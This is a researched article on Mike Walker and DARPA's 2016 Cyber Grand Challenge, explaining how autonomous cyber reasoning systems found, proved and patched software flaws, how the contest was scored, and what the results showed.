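# Mike Walker on autonomous cyber reasoning systems and AI-driven hacking

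## Who is Mike Walker, and why did he want machines to defend software?

Mike Walker is a computer security researcher and a research manager at Microsoft Research. At the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US Defense Department, he launched and ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for cyber reasoning systems, which are machines that find, prove and patch software flaws without human help. The two-year contest cost $58 million, according to his staff profile, Microsoft Research's *Mike Walker*. The final was in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, and DARPA (2016) confirmed that the winner was Mayhem, entered by the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure.

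Walker believed that attackers had a lasting advantage over human defenders that only automation could remove. In 2016 this was a research proposal backed by some prototypes. AI systems now do much of the work of finding bugs. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the most difficult cyber range (a mock network for practising attacks) that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. Nine months earlier, in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026), three senior figures in the industry, Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos, said that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them. DARPA returned to the subject with the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest for AI systems that secure open-source software, which ended in August 2025.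 DARPA says all seven finalists' systems are now open source.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do something it should not. For example, a program might set aside memory for a 64-character name but never check the length of the input. A 200-character name would then spill into neighbouring memory, and if the extra characters land in the right place, the sender can take control of the program. The missing check is the vulnerability, and the overlong name is an exploit, meaning an input or program that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a change to a program that removes or blocks a vulnerability. Here, a single line that rejects long names might be enough.

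A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's defenders do not yet know about. They therefore have no patch for it, and security products that look for known attacks have nothing to match. An abstract reproduced in security writer Bruce Schneier's *Studying Zero-Day Attacks* (2012) calls knowledge of such flaws "a free pass" for criminals, who can pick any target and stay undetected.

Hackers practise these skills in capture the flag (CTF), a contest in which teams attack and defend software for points. The organisers write programs with hidden weaknesses. Each team takes the programs apart to learn how they work (reverse engineering), then repairs its own copies and tries to break into its rivals' copies. The longest-running annual contest for experts takes place at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Walker's idea for a machine tournament drew on that contest.

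### From red teams to DARPA and Microsoft

Walker learned computer security by attacking systems. At Computer Sciences Corporation he served on a red team, a group of hired attackers who test a client's security, and helped develop a vulnerability scanner called HEAT. As a principal at the Intrepidus Group, a security firm, he worked on red teams that tested American financial and energy infrastructure. He also found flaws in prototype communications technologies for a DARPA programme named SAFER, according to the biography accompanying *Machine vs. Machine* (2015), the abstract of his talk on the first year of the contest. Before joining DARPA, he was also a lab leader and vulnerability researcher working on tools to bring supercomputer-scale automation to software safety, according to Microsoft Research.

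He also played in the DEF CON CTF finals, contributed challenges to the contest, coached teams and mentored the security competition club at Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology. DARPA hired him as a programme manager in January 2013. A year later, in *Introducing DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* at the ShmooCon security conference, Walker (2014) framed the project as a question: "Could a purpose-built supercomputer play DEFCON capture the flag?" He has since done policy work, including testimony to the President's Commission on Cybersecurity.

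At Microsoft Research he led special projects, two of which are public. One is a platform for fuzzing, the technique of feeding a program invalid or random data to expose its flaws. Microsoft (2020) released it as open source under the name OneFuzz, and Walker and Campbell, in *Introducing Microsoft's New Open Source Fuzzing Platform*, described how the company was already running it continuously against Windows. In August 2023 the maintainers of Microsoft's *OneFuzz* (2020) announced that they would archive the public version because the team was too small to serve both outsiders and the company. Microsoft still uses the platform internally, and its Windows security documentation, which links to a progress report from November 2025, still describes the OneFuzz service.

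The other project, Freta, searches snapshots of a Linux virtual machine's memory for hidden malware. Walker's team designed it to capture the memory without running code on the inspected machine, so the malware gets no warning. Walker describes the project in Microsoft Research's *Toward trusted sensing for the cloud*. According to an editor's note added there in February 2024, the public analysis portal has closed, though Walker's profile still lists Freta among his projects.

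Walker's latest known public statement is *Learn the rules* (2026), a Microsoft Research podcast episode with his colleague Weishung Liu, released on 3 November. Microsoft's description says he looks back on his career across hacker culture, cybersecurity and AI, shares lessons about trust, teamwork and leadership, and explains why hard problems call for curiosity, judgment, agility and an understanding of the rules.

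### The argument for machine speed

When DARPA opened the contest to competitors in June 2014, Walker described how defenders responded to an attack: experts, with some help from computers, identified it, wrote a patch and a signature (a pattern that security products use to recognise the attack), and distributed both to users everywhere. Months could pass between the first attack and the end of that process. Two years later, in a call with reporters before the final, he said that the work of understanding and reacting to unknown flaws was still "entirely manual".

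According to the best statistics Walker had, intruders could use a secret flaw for 312 days on average before anyone else discovered it, and software vendors then took a median of 24 days to produce a patch. Both times were falling, he said, but discovery, comprehension and reaction together still took about a year. He wanted machines to cut this "from a year to minutes or seconds". To work that fast, a machine would have to find the flaw, analyse it, weigh the risk of deploying a patch against the risk of waiting, and manage the deployment, all without human involvement.

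Besides the delay, defenders had to anticipate every flaw, while an attacker needed only one. If a program has fifty vulnerabilities and a good team finds and fixes forty-five, the attacker still has five ways in. More experts would help, but there are few of them, and every new release brings new code to examine. A machine can repeat its search on each version of each program at little extra cost, which is why Walker spoke of scale as well as speed. In *Machine vs. Machine* he wrote that the two together "may someday overturn today's attacker-dominated status quo".

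Automating defense reduces the asymmetry but does not remove it. A machine that finds forty-nine of fifty flaws still leaves one for an attacker to use. The argument also depends on defenders finding the flaws first, since attackers can use bug-finding machines too.

In 2014, two years before the machines met in their final, Walker made the strong claim that full automation was "the only effective approach" to the growing volume and variety of attacks. By the summer of 2015 he was more careful about what the machines could do. He compared them to the driverless vehicles in DARPA's 2004 Grand Challenge, which were not ready for highways, and warned that the first generation would neither compete meaningfully with expert analysts nor defend production networks. The contest was meant to give the prototypes "a league of their own". It could test only whether a start was possible, not his long-term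 claim about what defence would need.

### What the 312 days measured

Walker's average very probably comes from Bilge and Dumitras (2013), who reported the same number in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*. They searched the security company Symantec's records of files on customers' computers for malware that had used a vulnerability before its public disclosure. They found 18 such vulnerabilities, 11 of which had no previous record of use in zero-day attacks. The data covered 2008 to 2011, and the attacks lasted from 19 days to 30 months, according to Threatpost's *Zero-Day Attacks Thrive for Months Before Disclosure*.

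Eighteen attacks is a small sample for a claim about all software, and the durations vary so widely that the longest ones raise the mean. Leaving out the 30-month attack (about 913 days) lowers the mean from 312 days to roughly 277.

Walker's two figures also can't be meaningfully added, because the 312 days are a mean and the 24 days are a median. Their sum, 336 days, is neither the average exposure to a zero-day nor the typical one. A median doesn't reflect how long the slowest cases take. If five patches took 5, 10, 24, 100 and 300 days, for example, their median would be 24 days but their mean would be about 88. "About a year" is reasonable as an order of magnitude, but not as a baseline for measuring a machine's improvement.

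The 312-day figure is more likely too short than too long for the best-hidden flaws, because Bilge and Dumitras could count only zero-days that somebody had eventually disclosed. Walker made the general point in his account of Freta by retelling the story of Abraham Wald, the wartime statistician. Wald advised armouring bombers where returning aircraft had no bullet holes, because aircraft hit there had not returned. Microsoft Research's article argues that security data has the same bias, since the records mostly show clumsy attackers and miss the most capable ones.

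A 2017 study by the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, gives some idea of what lies outside the records. RAND obtained a private collection of exploits, spanning 2002 to 2016, from an anonymous research group. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reported that an exploit and its underlying vulnerability had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years. A quarter lasted less than eighteen months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. This is a different quantity from Walker's, because RAND measured how long flaws in one group's collection survived, whereas Bilge and Dumitras measured attacks on real computers. The owners of a collection also have good reason to keep the exploits that last. Still, both sets of data support the claim that mattered most to Walker's case, that a dangerous flaw can go unnoticed for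 a very long time.

A more serious gap is that the 24 days end when the vendor has a patch, which protects nobody until someone installs it. Slides on the Cyber Grand Challenge from ISSISP, a 2017 summer school on information security, list "patch generated" and "patch applied" as separate steps in a window of vulnerability that lasts days or months. Even if a machine found a flaw in one minute and wrote the patch in the next, a hospital that updates its systems once a quarter could remain exposed for three months. During that time it may be worse off than before, because attackers can study a published patch to learn where the flaw was.

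Walker wanted the machines to decide when to deploy a patch, but that works only where the machine has authority over the software it protects. In most organisations, somebody has to test the patch first and accept the downtime, and some devices cannot take patches at all. His promise to cut the time from a year to minutes was therefore plausible for finding and repairing flaws, but much less so for the full period when users are at risk.

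### "Automate or perish"

At Microsoft, Walker widened the case from the speed of patching to the design of computers. He set it out on Sunday 30 September 2018 at the annual meeting of the National Academy of Engineering in Washington, in a plenary talk listed in the programme as "Securing the IoT Explosion with Automation". The agenda is in the National Academy of Engineering's *Privacy and Security in the 21st Century* (2019), and the same volume has a summary of the talk, the National Academies' *Securing the Internet of Things*. (The Internet of Things, or IoT, is the mass of everyday objects with networked computers inside them.)

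This time Walker started from the number of devices. Organisations defended their servers, laptops and phones with security operations centres, where specialised analysts were on duty around the clock. Walker said those analysts would soon have to protect refrigerators, heart rate monitors and cars at motorway speed. According to him, insurers had told a luxury car brand that its vehicles were too easy to hack to insure. He also described a DARPA computer a tenth of a millimetre square that was in many ways more advanced than the original Macintosh. The mandate, he said, was "automate or perish", because no staff of analysts could manage the intrusions once there were billions of such devices.

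His remedy had two parts, starting with hardware. Each device should have a hardware root of trust, a component that checks a certificate to confirm that code is legitimate before it runs. The device then starts a small, heavily verified security system, separate from the main processor's ordinary work, that can inspect and modify code elsewhere on the device. An attacker who broke into an application would gain no foothold in the security system. Walker's example was the iPhone, which keeps certain keys in a separate enclave that treats the main processor as untrusted.

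This was a real addition to the 2016 argument, because a clever defending program is of little use if it shares a processor with malware that can switch it off. Walker's team had begun work on Freta that July with the same worry in mind. On devices that have one, the trusted core also helps with installation, because a defender can renew the device's security remotely through a channel that the attacker does not control. Walker said that the design "must come and is coming to even the tiniest" processors. This was a forecast about what manufacturers would pay for, and the phone he pointed to was an expensive one.

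AI was to do the analysts' work on top of that hardware by investigating, reasoning, making judgments, and finding and countering attacks no researcher had seen before. Walker compared the result to a biological immune system, in that one device's encounter with an attack would protect the others. He cited Mayhem as evidence that such machines were possible, and said that after years of "the structural disadvantages of human defense", AI would give defenders a chance "to level that playing field at last". He also conceded that the machines were not yet as good as people in many areas of computer security, and that learning to trust them would take testing, modelling and time.

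## How did the Cyber Grand Challenge test machines at hacking?

Walker needed a contest with a clear winner, but a referee can't simply measure how secure each machine has made its software. Results in computability theory by Alan Turing and Henry Rice imply that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it is free of flaws. In slides from November 2013, which DARPA (2014) kept among its contest documents, Walker asked whether anyone could compete "when the answers required to name a victor are undecidable".

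Walker's approach was "consensus evaluation", in which competitors test each other's work. If a rival breaks into a program, that program was insecure, and nobody has to prove anything about programs in general. Capture the flag (CTF) contests already worked this way and had ranked human experts for two decades. Each contest also uses new programs, so players can't look up the weaknesses.

Walker's other model was computer chess. Chess programs got their own tournament in 1970, and in 1977 one beat a grandmaster, Michael Stean. Walker credited measurable competition with an "innovation explosion" in those seven years. The comparison is limited because a chess program always plays the same game, while a machine that can break small contest programs may fail against a web browser.

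### Two ways in

DARPA announced the contest in October 2013 and offered two ways to enter. Open-track teams paid their own costs and kept the rights to their software. On the proposal track, DARPA paid selected teams $750,000 for each of two phases, and the government received rights to use the work. Teams on both tracks faced the same qualifier and scoring, and an open-track team that reached the final received $750,000. The prizes in the final were $2 million, $1 million and $750,000.

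Davidson reports in *A League of Extraordinary Machines* that 104 teams started, 28 took part in the June 2015 qualifier and seven reached the final. DARPA had spent $55 million by July 2016, before the final, so the $58 million given in Walker's Microsoft profile is probably the full cost.

### One program's path through a machine

A challenge binary was a small network service, written in C or a related language and supplied only in compiled form. Its planted flaws were memory-handling errors, such as the unchecked 64-character name described earlier. Suppose a service has that flaw but reads the name only if the first four bytes of the message, taken as a number x, satisfy 3x + 7 = 6,000,001.

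A cyber reasoning system could start by fuzzing the service and watching for crashes. Only one of about 4.3 billion four-byte values triggers this branch, so random guessing at a thousand tries a second would take about 50 days on average. Good fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and vary it further, but here a near miss reaches no new code, so it doesn't help guide the search.

Symbolic execution computes the answer instead. The machine treats x as an unknown, follows the program's instructions to the branch and passes the equation to a solver, which returns 1,999,998. In Vamosi's *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, a member of the team that built Mayhem compares the two methods to guessing an answer and solving the equation. But each branch can double the number of paths the machine has to examine, and thirty independent branches give more than a billion paths.

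The machines therefore combined the methods. Davidson worked on Xandra, the entry from the University of Virginia and the company GrammaTech. Xandra ran several fuzzers at once, passed the crashes they found to two exploit finders, one quick and one symbolic, and then checked the results. Its builders gave about 80 per cent of its computing power to offence.

Once the machine has the right x, a 200-character name crashes the service. That was enough in the qualifier, but the final required a stricter proof of vulnerability, which could take either of two forms:

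- **Controlled crash.** The program had to crash with values agreed in advance in two of the processor's registers, one of them the instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction. Davidson gives the requirement as at least 20 bits in each, which a crash would match by chance about once in a trillion times. This stood in for an attack that runs the intruder's own code.
- **Memory leak.** The machine had to extract four consecutive bytes from a page of memory that the referee's software filled with new pseudorandom data each time the program started. This stood in for the theft of a secret.

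The machine then repaired the program. A point patch fixes a particular flaw, in this case by rejecting names longer than 64 characters, so the machine must locate the flaw first. Generic armouring changes the whole program so that common kinds of exploit fail, even if the machine hasn't found a flaw. Xandra, for example, could place a marker at each legitimate destination in the code and check for it before certain jumps. If an overlong name redirected one of those jumps to an unmarked place, the program would stop instead of letting the attacker take control. The flaw remains, though, and the extra checks slow the program down.

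DARPA wanted point patches, which fix a specific flaw, because they would show that a machine understood the flaw. *House Rules*, by the scoring's designers, Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), describes how they penalised slow or bulky replacements to discourage general defences. But the programs were so small that one extra page of memory could wipe out a score. The organisers therefore padded each program with an embedded PDF and a calculation over its contents, neither of which the service needed. Teams could discover this in testing, remove the padding and use the freed memory and processing time for general defences.

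A blocked attack was therefore weak evidence that a machine had understood the flaw. The patches themselves were better evidence, and Walker said he had seen "very effective point patching" in the qualifier.

### DECREE, the air gap and the referees

DARPA built DECREE, a simplified extension of Linux, so that the contest would test reasoning about programs and not familiarity with an operating system. The interface it published for the contest had just seven functions, which let a program end, manage memory, exchange data and obtain random numbers. Challenge binaries ran on no other system and used no known network protocol, so off-the-shelf tools did not work without adaptation and a machine had to work out each protocol for itself. (The incompatibility was also a safety precaution.)

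For the final, DARPA supplied each team with a computer of about 1,000 processor cores. It then physically separated the machines from all outside networks with an air gap, so that nobody could help them. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge CFE Event Plan* (2016) required staff to remove every wireless device and disconnect every cable that crossed the air gap. After that, no digital media could enter, and a robot carried data out on discs.

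The qualifier had been less strict. Teams could restart a crashed server or correct a bug in their own code, as long as they used nothing a person had learned by studying the contest programs. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) calls such knowledge "fruit of the poisonous tree".

The referees' software handed out the programs, tested whether each machine's copies still worked and delivered the attacks. It also hid where each connection came from, so a machine had to filter traffic by its contents instead of blocking its rivals' addresses. Human referees could pause play, withdraw a program or discard a round if the equipment failed.

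Whenever a machine submitted a patched program, every rival received a copy. DARPA named this rule after Shannon's maxim, the principle that a defender should assume the enemy knows the system. The rule stopped machines from relying on secrecy and exposed each patch to six opponents looking for mistakes.

The rule also allowed copying. LegitBS (2016), the group that then ran DEF CON's contest, described an invented match in which one team downloads another's repair and adopts it because it runs faster. In the actual final, several teams planted back doors in their patches to punish anyone who copied them, though nobody reused a program containing one. Another team added a decoy flaw that looked easy to exploit under analysis but could not be reached on the contest hardware, and several rivals wasted attacks on it. The rule was partly meant to expose flaws that patches introduced by accident,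 but Price and colleagues found no case in which a machine exploited such a flaw in a rival's patch.

### The 2015 qualifier

On 3 June 2015 DARPA released 131 programs with 590 known flaws and gave the machines 24 hours to work on them. Five of the programs were diagnostic and did not count towards the ranking. The machines worked separately, so this was not yet a live match.

The best patches for each program, chosen from across all the machines, together mitigated all 590 flaws, meaning only that the organisers' own attacks on those flaws stopped working. No single machine came close to that total. Choosing the best patches also required the referees' test results, which a defender would not have.

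Walker also reported that the machines had proved at least one flaw in 73 per cent of the programs, or about 96 of them. This figure very probably describes the whole field, although accounts of the remark say that the machines did so "individually", which suggests one machine's result. According to LegitBS, all 28 teams together found flaws in "more than 99" of the 131 programs, about 76 per cent. If one machine had found flaws in 96, the other 27 would have added only a few, which is unlikely given that every machine fell far short of the combined patching result. The gap between 73 and 76 per cent may come from different rules for counting a flaw.

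On either figure, the machines blocked the known flaws in roughly a quarter of the programs even though none of them proved a flaw in those programs. Generic defences probably explain this, since they can stop an attack that the machine has never found.

### What a patch was worth

DARPA settled the scoring formula for the final in March 2014, after a period of public comment. For each program in each round, a machine scored:

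100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and depended on whether the program still passed its tests and how much time and memory it used. An increase of up to 5 per cent in either did not lower the score, but beyond that it fell steeply. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the program that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation, the score for offence, was 1 + x/6, where x was the number of rivals that the machine broke into. The maximum was therefore 400 points.

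Patching a program took its service down for one round. If a team submitted a replacement in round 10, the service was down in round 11 while rivals inspected the replacement, which went live in round 12. Availability was therefore zero in round 11, and because the scoring formula multiplies its terms, the team scored nothing for that program in that round, even for attacking.

A service that works perfectly, on a machine that is not using it to attack anyone, earns 200 points in a round, or 100 if a rival breaks in. If a rival would break in every round and a patch would stop it, leaving the program alone earns 100 points a round, while patching earns nothing in the first round after the patch is submitted and 200 in each later round. Patching therefore scores higher only if more than two rounds remain after submission. With two left, both choices earn 200 points, and with three, patching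 earns 400 and leaving the program alone earns 300. If nobody attacks the program, patching loses 200 points.

A machine usually had to decide whether to patch without knowing whether such an attack was coming. If p is the probability of an attack and k is the number of rounds left, the patch gains 100(k − 2) points with probability p and loses 200 with probability 1 − p. Patching raises the expected score when p is greater than 2/k, which is one in four with eight rounds left and one in ten with twenty left. This assumes the patch does no damage. A patch that halves availability never raises the expected score, because a working but slow service then earns the same 100 points as an exploited one.

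Alex Rebert, who led Mayhem's team, told Vamosi that the team estimated that chance from how quickly the machine found a bug. If it took only seconds, the team assumed that rivals would find the bug too, and Mayhem would patch. The team also had Mayhem send rivals inputs that crashed their programs but gave it no control over them, hoping that the rivals would take the penalty for a patch they didn't need. Rivals proved flaws in only 20 of the final's 82 programs, and Price and colleagues concluded that machines would have done better to wait for a successful attack before patching.

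The qualifier had rewarded different behaviour. There the organisers tested every replacement with their own attacks, and a machine that stopped none of them scored zero for that program. In the final, only rivals' attacks counted. Price and colleagues worked out the best scores for four strategies, shown here without the factor of 100 and with the cost of downtime left out:

| Strategy | Qualifier | Final, against one idle rival |
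|---|---|---|
| Attack and defend | 4 | 4 |
| Defend only | 2 | 2 |
| Attack only | 0 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 |

The final therefore measured whether a program survived these six opponents, a weaker test than whether it was secure. A machine could leave a serious flaw open all day and keep full marks for security if no rival found it. Using the published data, fuzyll calculated in *the only winning move* (2016) that a machine that did nothing would have scored about 258,500 points, enough for third place. This estimate may be somewhat too high, because attacks that failed only because every real competitor had patched could have succeeded against an idle machine. Price and colleagues accepted that using the organisers' attacks in the final as well might have shown more of the machines' defensive abilities.

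Attacking carried no such risk, because a machine could make up to ten attempts per round on each rival's copy of a program with no penalty for failure. Some teams therefore sent worthless attacks as cover for real ones. One machine guessed at the secret bytes at random and once got them right. In real security work, a tool that raises hundreds of false alarms uses up the time of the people who check them, but the formula did not account for that.

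The competition did little to test network defence, although DARPA had listed it among the skills it wanted to assess. Machines could install filters to catch attacks before they reached a program, but the scoring counted any delay the filters caused against the team. Most teams avoided using filters, some because they could not predict the penalty.

The contest also left out much of what makes real software hard to defend. The programs were tiny. A proof of vulnerability had to show control of a program's execution or a leak from its memory, so machines got no credit for finding a weak password or a missing permission check. A patch went live about ten minutes after a machine submitted it, without the installation delays found in most organisations.

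## What did the machines achieve in 2016, and what did that prove?

The final lasted just over nine hours on 4 August 2016. It had 96 rounds, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event. Some accounts give 95, probably because the numbering began at zero. The machines received 82 programs over the day. Team Shellphish (2017), in *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, the builders of third-placed Mechanical Phish, published these results:

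| Machine | Team | Score | Programs it broke into | Its own programs that rivals broke into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus | Deep Red | 251,759 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima | CSDS | 246,437 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy | disekt | 236,248 | 6 | 17 |

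The top three teams took the prizes, though DARPA needed until 7 August to verify third place.

The ranking is a poor guide to hacking skill. Mechanical Phish broke into the most programs and had the fewest of its own broken into, yet it came third, largely because it patched too much. Its builders, Team Shellphish, expected rivals to break into about 70 per cent of the programs, roughly the share that machines had crashed in the qualifier, so they had it patch nearly everything. Rivals broke into only 20 of 82, or 24 per cent. Mechanical Phish lost about 17,000 points to the downtime from patching. The team calculated that it would have scored 271,506, enough to win, if it had patched each program only after attacking it, assuming its rivals played as they did.

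The availability measurements were also uneven. Every machine ran an identical copy of a program in that program's first round, but average availability in those rounds ranged from 0.9824 for Mechanical Phish to 0.9985 for Jima. An error of that size throughout the game could have changed the order of second through sixth place, but not the winner.

The machines were much better at crashing programs than at taking control of them. Mechanical Phish found apparently exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced exploits for only 15. Its builders blamed part of the gap on scheduling faults and a stray line of code that stopped it from attacking programs made of several parts.

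Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that the machines together wrote 421 "new pieces of security software". Many of the patches did damage. Mechanical Phish patched 78 programs but withdrew the patches for 17, ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much. In tests before the final, fewer than 2 per cent of its patches had failed in these ways.

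A single patch could even hurt unrelated programs. According to Computerworld's *Mayhem wins $2M first prize DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge*, Rubeus issued a patch that used so much processor time that its other services slowed down, and later withdrew it. This probably caused the slump in fuzyll's data at round 27, when Rubeus earned 744 points and an idle machine would have earned 2,800. Mechanical Phish had a similar collapse in round 40 after patching a single program, but its builders attributed the collapse to a fault in the scoring.

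Team Shellphish also estimated what a machine that did nothing would have scored. It made a harsher assumption than fuzyll did, counting the idle machine as exploited on a program in every round after any machine had first broken into that program. The idle machine would still have come third, with 255,678 points. On either estimate, five of the seven machines scored lower than they would have by doing nothing.

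### How Mayhem stopped and still won

Mayhem was well ahead when it stopped submitting patches and attacks. In the early afternoon, its team noticed that the traffic logs showed nothing from the machine, which they had programmed to send something every round, even if only a decoy. They asked DARPA to reboot it. Officials paused the game, found no fault in the hardware or the contest framework, and refused to reboot it. Walker explained that only such a fault justified a restart. He said Mayhem had to remain autonomous, and "sometimes that means autonomous systems fail".

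The team never established the cause. In interviews with Vamosi, members guessed that data had arrived faster than Mayhem could process it, perhaps because of a failing disk. Mayhem fell further behind until it was submitting work for rounds that had already ended, which DARPA's system rejected. Near the end, one late submission apparently succeeded because its target was still in play. The team's account makes it very unlikely that Mayhem went quiet because it had calculated that acting was too risky, a possibility raised in TechBeacon's *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge recap*.

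Accounts of when Mayhem stopped working range from about halfway through the contest to the last 30 rounds. According to Team Shellphish, its last attack before the failure succeeded in round 49. In fuzyll's data, Mayhem outscored an idle machine in every round from 7 to 29 but never after round 37. It led Xandra by 9,544 points at the end of round 49, and Xandra narrowed the gap by only 1,538 points in the remaining 46 rounds.

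Mayhem earned its lead, and kept it after it stopped working because inactivity lost it few points. Its programs continued to run at full speed, and rivals had few working attacks against them. Alex Rebert, the team's leader, called this partly an artefact of the scoring. Szoldra reports in *A team of hackers won $2 million by building a machine* that the other six machines also had difficulty with the later programs. On a real network, a defender that stopped working halfway through the day would leave every new flaw open.

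The fault may have been ordinary. DARPA's practice sessions usually lasted about 30 minutes, and one member of Mayhem's team said the team had never tested it in a game as long as the final. An operator could have diagnosed the fault or restarted the machine, but the contest rules did not allow either.

### Famous bugs, rewritten

DARPA included new versions of notorious flaws to see whether machines could have dealt with the originals. One was modeled on the flaw behind SQL Slammer, a worm that disabled 75,000 systems in under ten minutes in 2003. *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* (Zurier, 2016) reported that six of the seven machines patched this flaw and six proved it existed. One of the event's commentators said a machine found and patched it within a five-minute window. Another recreated Heartbleed, a flaw that had exposed secrets on internet servers for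 nearly two and a half years before anyone announced it. Six machines patched it, but only one proved it existed.

Some of the six proofs of Slammer may have been copied from rival machines. Each machine received the network traffic reaching its own programs, including rivals' attacks, and could replay an attack that worked. Aitel (2017) asked about this on a security mailing list, in *CGC Wrapup Video*, and Jordan Wiens, who had helped to analyse the final, replied that replaying "was absolutely a thing". Only one machine proved Heartbleed, so it can't have copied its proof from a rival. But at least five others patched Heartbleed without proving it, probably with the kind of generic defences that had worked in the qualifier.

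The hardest of these programs imitated crackaddr, a 2002 flaw in the email server Sendmail. The function that read email addresses could write past the end of its allotted memory. Lunge Technology's *Challenge Information* lists the program as live in rounds 33 to 47. Walker told Communications of the ACM that researchers had published papers on why automated tools couldn't find this bug. He said one of the machines had now found it, worked out how to reach it and proved it, which he called "a huge thing."

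Sources appear to disagree about which machine found crackaddr. TechBeacon reported that only Mechanical Phish did. According to the National Academies' summary of his 2018 talk, Walker credited Mayhem with "a world-class feat of bug hunting" on one of the remixed historical problems. The summary doesn't name the bug, so the two accounts may concern different programs. If both refer to crackaddr, the evidence favours Mechanical Phish, because TechBeacon names the bug and Aitel's notes on the video analysis mention Rubeus and Mechanical Phish, not Mayhem, as attacking historically interesting programs.

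Machines also found flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. Xandra found one that the contest's designers didn't know about, which is good evidence that the search methods were not just tuned to expected answers.

*DARPA CGC Recap* (Wiens, 2017) describes the best evidence for Walker's argument about speed, an exchange between two machines. The attacker overflowed a buffer on the stack, where a program keeps temporary data, and stole secret bytes while disguising the address it was reading. The defender responded as quickly as the rules allowed with a patch that stopped the program from running code on the stack. The attacker then got past the patch by rebuilding its exploit from fragments of the program's own code. But the address now appeared undisguised in the traffic, and the defender installed a network filter that blocked it.

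Wiens estimated that all this took less time than very good human attackers would have needed to exploit the original flaw, at least if they were using unfamiliar tools under stress. He couldn't tell why the machines acted this way, and some of the teams couldn't explain their own machines' behaviour either. The patch came from a standard set that the defender applied to several programs, so the exchange may have been a series of stock responses that happened to fit together.

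### Against the human teams

The next day Mayhem became the first machine to enter the DEF CON CTF. Walker said beforehand that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking," but he planned to watch the first few minutes, when automation might have an advantage.

Mayhem came last of 15 teams. LegitBS gave it 72,047 points. The winners, Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP), got 113,555, and the team just above Mayhem got 73,368. Mayhem pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game.

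The DEF CON organisers had adapted their contest to DARPA's platform so that Mayhem could take part, but they used at most about a dozen programs, all difficult, compared with the final's 82 of mixed difficulty. DARPA feared that details of its infrastructure would leak, so the organisers had to build a separate version, which they had little chance to test with Mayhem. Players told Vamosi, in *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, that this version swapped the sender and the receiver in the traffic records. Human teams noticed and swapped them back, but Mayhem could not interpret the data.

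The rules for this match let people work on Mayhem, and Rebert spent much of a night fixing the problem. Mayhem then found a few more crashes. Its score doesn't show how an autonomous machine would do on equal terms, because faulty data held it back and a person helped it recover. Another team used its Cyber Grand Challenge machine alongside its human players and finished tenth, which was Shellphish's place in LegitBS's results.

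PPP, whose members included some of Mayhem's builders, sometimes copied Mayhem's patches because they knew the machine didn't add back doors. They saw other teams copying the patches too.

Walker later said that Mayhem had exploited a flaw that no human team exploited during the two-day contest. The players' account supports part of this. George Hotz, a well-known hacker on PPP, had found a bug that let an attacker write a single zero byte in the wrong place, and was still struggling to exploit it when Mayhem used the same bug against his team. Mayhem's exploit changed the last byte of a saved address. This made the program restore the wrong variables, which opened a second way to attack it.

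This confirms that Mayhem produced a difficult exploit before the eventual winners did. Walker's statement that all 14 human teams failed to exploit the bug over the two days is plausible, but these accounts don't establish it, and LegitBS's announcement of the results doesn't mention Mayhem's exploit. The podcast that carried the players' account belongs to ForAllSecure, the company behind Mayhem.

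### What Walker thought the final proved

On the evening of the final, Walker said in DARPA's announcement that the contest had provided "clear proof of principle that machine-speed, scalable cyber defense is indeed possible". He compared this limited achievement to the Wright brothers' first flight, which covered only a short distance.

At the awards ceremony the next morning, Walker was more specific about the machines' limits, according to *DARPA*, a Department of Defense article on the event. He said the prototypes worked only on a very simple research operating system and used a huge amount of computing power to examine small services. They had found impressive bugs, but real ones were more complex, and the machines needed much more engineering before they could guard a working network. He still asked the audience to imagine networks "where zero day cannot happen to anybody".

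The final supports the claim about speed. Machines found, proved and patched flaws in unfamiliar programs within minutes, without human help. The evidence for "scalable" is much weaker, because the programs were small and no machine proved a flaw in 62 of the 82. Many members of Team Shellphish thought DECREE's simplicity was the main reason the contest was possible with existing technology. They called their own machine "a glorified research prototype". It could handle ordinary Linux programs only if those programs used a very limited set of the operating system's functions.

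### Stanley and Deep Blue

Walker had compared the project to driverless cars from the start. When DARPA (2013) announced the contest, he called the agency's earlier vehicle challenges "the dawn of the self-driving car revolution" and said he intended a similar revolution in information security. By his 2015 USENIX talk, he was using the comparison to lower expectations. At the 2016 ceremony, his example was Stanley, the car that won DARPA's desert race in 2005. He said Stanley was full of computers and sensors and couldn't handle traffic, but it had earned its place in the Smithsonian by "redefining what was possible", and its descendants were now driving on American streets. Pellerin (2017), in *DARPA Programs Create Defense Systems for Data, Networks*, noted that Mayhem was on display at the Smithsonian too, in the National Museum of American History.

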